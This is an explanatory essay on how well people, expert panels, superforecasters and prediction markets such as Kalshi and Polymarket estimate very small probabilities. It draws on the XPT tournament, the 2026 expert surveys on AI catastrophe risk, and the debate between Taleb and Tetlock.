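In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) offered people insurance against very unlikely losses, with a large amount of real money at stake. Many would not pay anything, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. An average hides this split. If the expected loss is $1, and seven people out of ten pay nothing while three pay $20, the average payment is $6. Someone who saw only that average could wrongly conclude that everyone gives the risk six times the weight it deserves.

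Neither group seems to respond much to the probability. When Schade and colleagues left the chance of loss vague, people's worry predicted what they would pay much better than their estimates of the probability did, and making the loss a thousand times more likely had almost no effect on payments. These participants were not given an exact figure, so this is weaker evidence about how people respond to one, but it agrees with the flat premiums for the chemical plant.

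Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post for the Forecasting Research Institute, says people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Real disasters have a similar effect. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade, although the risk may not have changed in the same way.

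It is less clear why people ignore a small risk in the first place. Sunstein suggests that they treat a risk below some threshold as "safe" and stop thinking about its size. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest that people are being more rational than that, because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort and many decide it isn't worth it. That could explain why homeowners go without flood insurance, but it is less convincing for experiments that tell people the probability, unless the effort lies in working out what such a small number means.

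If there is a threshold, stating the risk over a longer period may raise it above that threshold. When people learned that the chance of dying on a car trip was 0.00000025, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. In another study, people were more willing to wear one after hearing that they had a one-in-three chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving than after hearing that the chance was 0.00001 per trip. At about two trips a day, these are the same risk. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments with high stakes. The effect was just as large when people also learned from experience, but very long periods made them less sensitive to the size of the probability.

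Chicago Booth's *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* suggests presenting a 1% yearly flood risk as 10% over ten years, and a 0.1% yearly risk as 18% over 200 years, which is longer than anyone will own a house. A 0.01% yearly risk would take more than a thousand years to reach 10%, which limits how much this method can help with the smaller risk.

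## Why do estimates of small risks drift toward the middle?

People often have to estimate a risk without being given a figure. They tend to guess too high for rare events and too low for common ones, a pattern called compression toward the middle.

The best-known evidence is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as strokes and heart disease. The true numbers differed by a factor of about a million, but the average estimates by a factor of only about a thousand. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates covered about half the true range, so a hundredfold difference between two causes would typically have looked like a tenfold one.

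Vivid memories explain some of the errors. For example, participants thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide killed more. But estimates also drifted toward the middle among causes of death that were equally dull or equally dramatic, and warning people about these biases did not remove them.

To give participants a starting point, the psychologists told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another group that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were correct, but the second group gave lower estimates for most causes of death. The estimates drifted toward the middle of the range people had in mind, and one reference figure was enough to move that range. This middle was well below 50%, since even heart disease killed well under 1% of Americans a year.

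### Random errors near zero

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that random error alone can push estimates toward the middle. In their model, a person has a belief about a probability and makes some random error when turning it into a number. Near zero, that error can raise the estimate further than it can lower it.

Suppose people's answers are three percentage points above or below what they believe, with equal chance, and anyone whose answer would be negative says zero. Someone who believes a risk is 1% then answers 4% or 0%, which averages 2%. Someone who believes it is 0.01% answers 3.01% or 0%, which averages about 1.5%. The beliefs differ by a factor of 100, but the average answers differ by a factor of about 1.3, even though nobody deliberately gave a moderate answer.

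A different kind of error distorts estimates less. If people multiply or divide the odds by ten with equal chance, a belief of 1% becomes 9.2% or 0.1%, which averages 4.6%. A belief of 0.01% becomes 0.1% or 0.001%, which averages 0.05%. Both averages are about five times too high, but the first is still 92 times the second. Errors of this kind also leave a group's median about where it should be, so for small risks the mean of the answers can be much higher than the median.

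The same errors look different when we group by estimate instead of by true risk. Imagine 100 dams with a true risk of 1% and 100 with a true risk of 0.01%, all assessed with these tenfold errors. About 100 dams get an estimate of 0.1%, half of them from each group, so their average risk is about 0.5%, five times the estimate. The 50 or so dams with an estimate of 0.001% have a true risk of 0.01%, ten times the estimate. Small risks are overestimated on average, but the lowest estimates are too low. Someone who collects many estimates and relies on the lowest will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

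### Falling back on a default

Not all compression is accidental. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber argue that people who are unsure of an answer move it toward a default, meaning the number they would give if they knew nothing. In its simplest form, the answer is

λp + (1 − λ)d,

where p is the person's rough belief, d is the default and λ is how much they trust the belief. With λ at 0.9 and a default of 50%, a belief of 1% becomes 5.9% and a belief of 0.01% becomes 5.0%. With a default of 10%, the answers are 1.9% and 1.0%. A small amount of caution is enough to hide nearly all of the hundredfold difference.

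Enke and Graeber tested this by asking participants how certain they were of their answers. The less certain people were, the more compressed their answers, both when they estimated probabilities and when they chose between gambles. This offers another explanation for probability weighting. More complicated problems increased the compression. Describing a problem with ten possible outcomes instead of two, without changing the probabilities that mattered, pulled answers toward a lower number, as expected if people's default were one in ten.

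The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Taking the median of many answers removes most random error, but it doesn't correct a default that everybody shares.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most dramatic example of a changing default may come from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in addition to its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds ("1 in so many") and showed examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million.

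The first answer is 750,000 times as high as the second. Random errors that are as likely to be high as low would not move a median that far, but a change in where people start could. People may have started from the numbers between 1 and 99 when answering in percentages, and from the examples in front of them when answering in odds.

The institute changed the format and the examples together, so nobody can tell from the survey which mattered more. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the tournament, disagreed about this. One attributed the difference to the odds format, arguing that people mostly see percentages for things like elections and odds for things like lotteries, so 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" would therefore choose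 very different numbers in the two formats.

Another reader suspected that the examples were responsible and proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing tiny risks, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing ordinary probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails. The institute had tried neither combination of format and examples.

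Neither median is a usable estimate of extinction risk. The 5% depended on how the question was worded, and the lower figure isn't credible. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at about 1 in a million per century, well above the median of 1 in 15 million for all causes together.

### Do experts and superforecasters do the same?

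An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' figures by a factor of a thousand, they would still be far more consistent than the public, but their published estimates would be useless as absolute numbers.

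The tournament's results give each side some support. In Hadshar's summary, the median superforecaster put the risk that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35%. Superforecasters evidently do not treat 1% as the lowest possible answer. But the briefing for the question about extinction from AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median for 2100 was 3%, close enough to suggest that the list influenced them. The superforecasters saw the same list and had a median of 0.38%, so the list cannot be the whole explanation.

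No published study appears to have given experts or superforecasters both versions of the question. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." He thought the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

### Two groups of experts in 2026

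Two studies from 2026 seem to show experts disagreeing by much more than a factor of ten. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments do nothing new. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). LEAP is a standing panel that had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it.

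It would be tempting to blame the question format, but the two studies did not ask about the same thing.

| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy | Over 10% of the world's people die within five years |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mid-2026 to 2030 |
| Form of answer | 100 points spread over five levels of harm | Probability of the event by a given date |
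| Group figure | Mean | Median |
| Who answered | 34 to 163 experts per risk, each rating only their own areas | Members of a standing panel of AI experts |
| Result | 10% or more for 18 risks, 21.5% for the highest | 0.3% |

Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so LEAP's definition of a catastrophe involves at least 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's. The Delphi study also counts events in which nobody dies. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* lists "authoritarian lock-in" and the collapse of infrastructure across a continent as catastrophic. During a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial limit from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. News reports can leave out these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the highest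 figures as a 20% chance that AI would become dangerously good at weapons or do harm that might kill millions of people.

LEAP's answers suggest how much the definition matters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. This figure is rough because it combines two medians, but it falls within the 12.8% to 21.5% range of the Delphi study's five most severe risks. The same panel therefore gave figures about fifty times apart for two definitions of disaster. Different definitions could produce a gap of that size between the two studies even if the experts agreed and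 the format didn't mislead them.

The choice of experts and the use of the mean probably widened the gap. Some of the Delphi experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They also took the mean of the experts' estimates. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the mean is 2.1% and the median is 0.1%.

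The format may still have contributed. Someone with no idea how to spread 100 points over five levels might put 20 on each, and the two highest averages for the catastrophic level were 21.5% and 21.0%. That could be a coincidence, since most of the risks scored well below 20%. An overall estimate from the experts would help show how consistent the 24 answers are, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for one. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and probably share causes.

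### Can better questions help?

One proposal is to let people answer on a logarithmic scale, where 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally far apart. In *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (2000), Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues designed a similar scale for patients, with a magnifying glass over the part between 0% and 1%. In theory, this could help. If people move their answers a tenth of the way toward an even chance in log-odds rather than in percentages, beliefs of 1% and 0.01% become 1.6% and 0.025%, which are still 63 times apart. But more room for small answers doesn't guarantee better ones. Participants in the study of causes of death could write any number they liked and still compressed the range, while the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million was probably too low.

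There is more evidence on reference risks, but it is mixed. Kunreuther and his co-authors found that comparisons with familiar dangers helped people distinguish safe chemical plants from dangerous ones. But the references for car accidents and electrocution also shifted people's estimates of everything else. References therefore seem better for ranking risks than for estimating their size. Morris suggests asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, that of being struck by lightning. A series of such comparisons could narrow down an estimate without anyone naming a number, but the choice of references might still influence the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test such methods by checking whether forecasters contradict themselves and how well they do in simulated worlds, where the true probabilities are known.

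A third approach is to break an unlikely event into steps that are each fairly likely. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of six steps and arrives at about 5%. Six equally likely steps give a product of 1% if each has a 46% chance and 0.01% if each has a 22% chance. People can tell 46% from 22% much more easily than 1% from 0.01%. The method also reduces the drift toward the middle. If someone moves the estimate for every step a tenth of the way toward 50%, the two products become about 1.05% and 0.02%. Moving the final estimates a tenth of the way toward 50% would instead give 5.9% and 5.0%.

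But splitting a question into steps can also create errors. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is 90%, but moving each estimate a tenth of the way toward 50% cuts that to 54%. A long list of steps can make a likely event look doubtful. People also overlook ways the event could happen that aren't on the list. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram left out branches, participants put far too little of the missing probability under "all other problems". An estimate built from one chain of steps will be too low if the disaster can also happen in other ways.

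The best evidence for training concerns forecasting in general. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that less than an hour of instruction improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% in tournaments on world events. Those scores hardly change when someone says 1% instead of 0.01%, so the training could have improved forecasts on ordinary questions without helping people judge very rare events.

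## How accurate are the best human forecasters on events they call very unlikely?

Some people are consistently better than others at forecasting world events. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored tournaments in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a nuclear test in North Korea. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, called its top 2% each year "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead of the others in later years. If anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk by judgement alone, superforecasters probably can.

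IARPA did not design its tournaments to measure accuracy on very unlikely events. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, the organisers picked questions about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely, because questions that nearly everyone gets right don't help identify the better forecasters. Forecasters still gave many answers near zero, partly because less time remains for an event to happen as its deadline approaches. A coup by the end of the year, for example, is much less likely on 30 December than in June. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from these tournaments. About one in eight was at most 5% or at least 95% and was made within two weeks of the question's closing date. Judging an event unlikely because little time remains is easier than judging a risk that stays small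 for decades.

### The record near zero

Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the winning team, sells superforecasters' predictions and has published their record. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the company's open website on the same 108 questions. When members of the open site gave an outcome a probability near zero, averaging 0.4%, it happened 6.5% of the time. Superforecasters did not show this overconfidence. Across the whole scale, their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the open site.

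Karvetski concludes that people can take a superforecaster's probability at face value. That is reasonable for a forecast of 30%, but an average error of 1.4 points is larger than the gap between 1% and 0.01%. Someone who called every 1% risk 0.01% would still look excellent on this measure. Karvetski does not report how many questions drew forecasts below 5%, 2% or 1% from superforecasters, or how often those events happened. Even if all 108 questions had been about events with a 1% chance, we would expect only about one of those events to happen. The superforecasters made 59,756 forecasts, about 550 per question, but all the forecasts on a question share one outcome.

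Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a longer list of questions. Its first calibration chart, in *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (Metaculus, 2016), used 48 questions, and the lowest group of forecasts ran from 1% to 5%. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) covers 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 questions available by August 2024. It plots how often events happened at each forecast level but doesn't give the number of questions in the lowest groups either.

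He did find a flaw in such records that matters for rare events. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be answered yes in 2026, but it can't be answered no until 2030. Anyone who checks the record in 2027 will therefore count the events that happened early and leave out those that haven't happened. In 2008, for example, the US Geological Survey put the chance of a large earthquake in one part of California at under 10% over 30 years, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. Counting that forecast now, while leaving out those for places where nothing has happened yet, could make the Survey look less accurate than it is.

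Only 35 of the 2,018 Metaculus questions had a deadline after Lehmann collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of events, compared with the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That is more than the 0.99-point difference between a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk. Leaving out questions whose deadlines have not passed removes the bias, and Metaculus adjusts for it in its public record.

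Long-range forecasts have almost no track record. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counts 2,337 questions resolved by March 2023, of which only eight had scorable forecasts from five years before they resolved.

### What happens when forecasts are rounded

Friedman and his co-authors tested how finely forecasters can divide the probability scale by splitting it into bins, rounding each forecast to the middle of its bin, and checking whether the scores got worse. Rounding a forecaster's 2% and 12% to the same number should worsen the scores only if the two forecasts reflect a real difference in likelihood.

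US intelligence analysts often use seven verbal categories, from "remote" to "almost certain". If the categories are equally wide, the lowest covers forecasts from 0% to 14%, and rounding turns them all into about 7%. Rounding made the median Brier score for superforecasters' low forecasts 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%.

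Rounding can help because many people's low forecasts are too low. On the Brier score, a forecast of 7% does better on average than one of 2% if such events happen more than about 4.6% of the time. Members of Good Judgment's open site would also have done better to say 7%, because the events they gave a near-zero chance happened 6.5% of the time.

Superforecasters' low forecasts are informative enough to tell at least something like 1% from 7%, but the test cannot show whether superforecasters can tell 1% from 0.01%. Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 probability bins. Each would be about nine percentage points wide, so both risks would fall in the lowest one. The researchers also changed every forecast of 0% to 1% to avoid infinite penalties on the log score. The Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 1% as for one of 0.01%.

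The forecasters may not have been trying to make such fine distinctions. About three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, a scale with no values between 0% and 5%, and 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

Practice might help. In the same data, people who had an hour of training or had answered more questions could use more bins, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. Karger and colleagues have proposed exercises in simulated worlds to let forecasters practise on probabilities below 1%. The original tournaments gave them little reason to practise on probabilities that small.

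### Four months of argument about extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chances of very unlikely disasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Over four months and four stages, they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

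It would take fairly little evidence to move someone from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 to the AI experts' 3%. The likelihood ratio needed is about 8, which is what three heads in a row provide in favor of a two-headed coin rather than a fair one. But if there is a right answer, at least one of the medians is off by a factor of at least 2.8.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been patiently weighing faint clues about the future, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and had done so more freely when no outcome would embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for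 the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run estimates of AI risk.

Two people can agree about the next few years and still disagree about whether humans could control a much more capable AI system in 2070. Nothing either of them knew in 2022 could settle that, so similar short-run forecasts and very different long-run ones aren't necessarily a sign of bias. Participants' mistakes about what the others thought are harder to excuse, because they had months to find out.

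### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no difference in accuracy on those questions between superforecasters and experts answering in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

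However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts "no change" will do well on such questions whether the chance was 1% or 0.01%, and so will a person who treats the two as the same. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

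The largest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
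| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants overestimated at least one technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was that these machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million tonnes that year.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views on extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3% or the reverse. That may partly be because the participants differed so little in accuracy.

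More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### When an unlikely event happens

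Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone does not show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. It is still evidence for the experts' forecast over theirs, because the experts gave that result 3.7 times the probability.

A single surprise is stronger evidence against a forecaster when the forecast was lower. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a forecaster's low figures are badly wrong. If that would mean that events the forecaster puts at 2.3% really happen 10% of the time, one such event raises your suspicion to 19%. If it would mean that events the forecaster puts at 0.01% really happen 1% of the time, one such event raises it to 84%. People who say "one in ten thousand" can therefore lose most of their credibility after one event, though it may be a very long time before such an event happens.

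Several surprises are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are separate. If the four AI results in the table were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and the superforecasters' figures would imply only a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the results were not independent, because faster progress in AI made each of them more likely. At the other extreme, a superforecaster might have thought that progress fast enough for Olympiad gold would also bring the other three results. In that case, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%.

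*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when it would happen.

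Todd found similar errors elsewhere. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

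Some forecasters underestimated AI progress even though they knew about earlier underestimates. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time could do so for tasks of about five hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

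Lists of this kind can make forecasters look worse than they are. Lehmann's bias applies to them, because Todd's 7% had a deadline at the end of 2027 and the researchers' median was decades away. Without OpenAI's announcement, neither forecast would have counted as an error or a success in October 2026. The Olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so an early medal could also count against forecasters long before a later one could count in their favour. People who collect failed forecasts also rarely include the unlikely events that didn't happen. Todd mentions one success, that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

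Some forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described rapid progress toward superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests overstate what AI can do in real work. He found that task lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 times too long when compared with data on OpenAI's own research. A forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on tests while overestimating progress in useful work.

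Metaculus forecasts on AI questions up to March 2023 had a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But Metaculus' own review, *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record*, covered 64 questions, too few to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

Even with these allowances, superforecasters probably underestimated the chance of fast progress in AI. They made the tournament forecasts before anyone knew which would fail, and they made a similar mistake four years later. Their estimates seem to have been too low by a factor of a few, on events they put between 2% and 20%. Nobody can tell from this whether their figures near 0.01% are about right or too low by a factor of a hundred. Participants who thought extinction unlikely because they expected slow progress now have more reason to raise their estimates than those who thought people would keep control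 even of very capable systems.

### Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong way to study extreme risks. Tetlock and his co-authors report that in 2022 Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" and said it used sports-like contests to build survival functions, which give the probability that a loss will exceed any given size. Taleb and his colleagues preferred extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of very large events from the pattern of the largest ones on record.

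In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb distinguishes between forecasting whether an event will happen and forecasting how much harm it will do. Suppose each tenfold increase in a disaster's death toll makes it only five times less likely. If a disaster that kills 1 million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, one that kills 10 million has a 0.2% chance and one that kills 100 million has a 0.04% chance. The expected deaths per year are then 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, respectively. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. A forecaster could have an excellent record of predicting whether a disaster will happen, whatever its size, and still be wrong about the rare ones that do most of the harm.

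Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never set out to measure extreme risks. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, and superforecasters did improve on those. But they concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle extreme risks. They add that neither side knows how rare an event has to be before the skill disappears.

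Their illustration of forecasting skill helps explain why it might. Superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must also raise the alarm in 50% of harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters must do so in 67%. About one superforecaster alarm in 60 is correct if 1% of cases are real threats, and about one in 6,000 if 0.01% are. The superforecasters are better at both rates, but in the second case the accuracy of a forecast still depends almost entirely on knowing how rare the threats are.

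Tetlock and colleagues also criticise Taleb's alternative. Taleb wants strong precautions against risks that could ruin a whole system, even if they lead to many false alarms. But he agrees that some claims of risk are frivolous, and nobody can dismiss one without judging it improbable. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider could stop them. Tetlock and Taleb tried to write a paper together in 2013 but never finished it. Karger and colleagues, who include Tetlock, recall that Tetlock did not accept Taleb's idea of making institutions robust against extremes as a substitute for estimating probabilities. Such protection is very expensive, so a government has to choose which dangers to protect against first.

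Taleb is right that a good tournament record does not show skill at judging 0.01% risks, and Tetlock's side no longer disputes this. But governments need estimates anyway, as Tetlock argues. In his example, a US president who learns in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has risen from 1% to 10% would have good reason to act, and better reason if the advisers had a track record. Extreme value theory does not settle the argument for AI risks, because it extrapolates from past losses and there are few or none of the relevant kind.

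### Asking more experts

Averaging many people's estimates can fail to correct for the unreliability of individual estimates. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) compared expert forecasts from several fields over several decades with the true values. When each expert gave a single number for a quantity, the errors were fat-tailed. Most guesses were reasonable, but a few were wrong by enormous amounts, often enough to keep the average from stabilizing as more experts were added.

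A larger panel is more likely to include such an outlier. In Cooke's data, larger and more diverse panels did worse, and he doubts that any method of combining single numbers will work well in such cases. This seems to conflict with the persuasion tournament, where taking the median helped a good deal. Both results may be right, because many tournament questions asked for the probability of an event, while Cooke's warning is about guesses of quantities.

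A probability on a single yes-or-no question can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points, so a few wild answers have a limited effect on an average. Errors measured as ratios have almost no limit. The public's two estimates of extinction risk, for example, differed by a factor of 750,000. A yearly failure rate is a quantity, so an expert who says only "one in ten thousand a year" is giving the kind of answer that Cooke distrusts.

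He recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution and combining those instead. For a failure rate, an expert might give a low value that the rate has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. When experts answered this way, larger and more diverse panels were more accurate, and giving more weight to experts with better measured records improved the results further. Unlike a single number, a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 for a dam shows that the expert cannot tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

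## Do prediction markets price unlikely events correctly?

A prediction market combines opinions by letting people bet against each other. On the American exchange Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People usually read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance, which is right only if the prices are calibrated. Sunstein expected markets to handle small risks better than individuals do.

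The price need not equal traders' average belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) recounts the economist Charles Manski's result that if traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have, a price of p is compatible with any average belief from p² to 2p − p². At a price of 1 cent, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.99%. Under other assumptions about how much people bet, the price does equal the average belief.

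Bettors at racetracks have long lost more on longshots than on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, meaning that bets on unlikely outcomes cost more than their chance of winning justifies. A small error in a low price leads to a large percentage loss. If 5-cent contracts pay out 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of their money. If 95-cent contracts pay out 98% of the time, the error is larger, but their buyers gain only about 3%.

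### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 contracts from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They took the last price before each market closed and, where people had traded earlier, one price a day for up to ten days before that. They counted both the "yes" and the "no" price of each trade, which gave them 313,972 prices. A third of these were 10 cents or less.

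Events with higher prices happened more often. But people who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the "yes" contracts, which implies that these contracts paid out about 3.4% of the time at 5 cents, 2.4% at 4 cents, 1.4% at 3 cents and 0.3% at 2 cents. The line gives a negative probability at 1 cent, so it can't be used to estimate how often the cheapest contracts paid out.

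The bias was present even in the most heavily traded fifth of markets, and it was strongest where the average bet was largest. It seemed weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

### Three averages of the same trades

Polymarket is a larger exchange where people bet with a digital currency tied to the dollar. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades made there by 2.48 million accounts. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had kept the contract until the outcome was known. For purchases under 10 cents, the average return depended on the averaging method.

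| What counts equally | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An "event" here is a group of related contracts, such as an election with one contract for each candidate. Averaging returns by event instead of by contract can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose longshot buyers gained 20% on an event with a single contract and lost 10% on each of the nine contracts in another event. The average over the ten contracts is −7%, but the average over the two events is +5%. If the buyers had spent $50 on the first event and $950 on the second, they would have lost 8.5% of their money.

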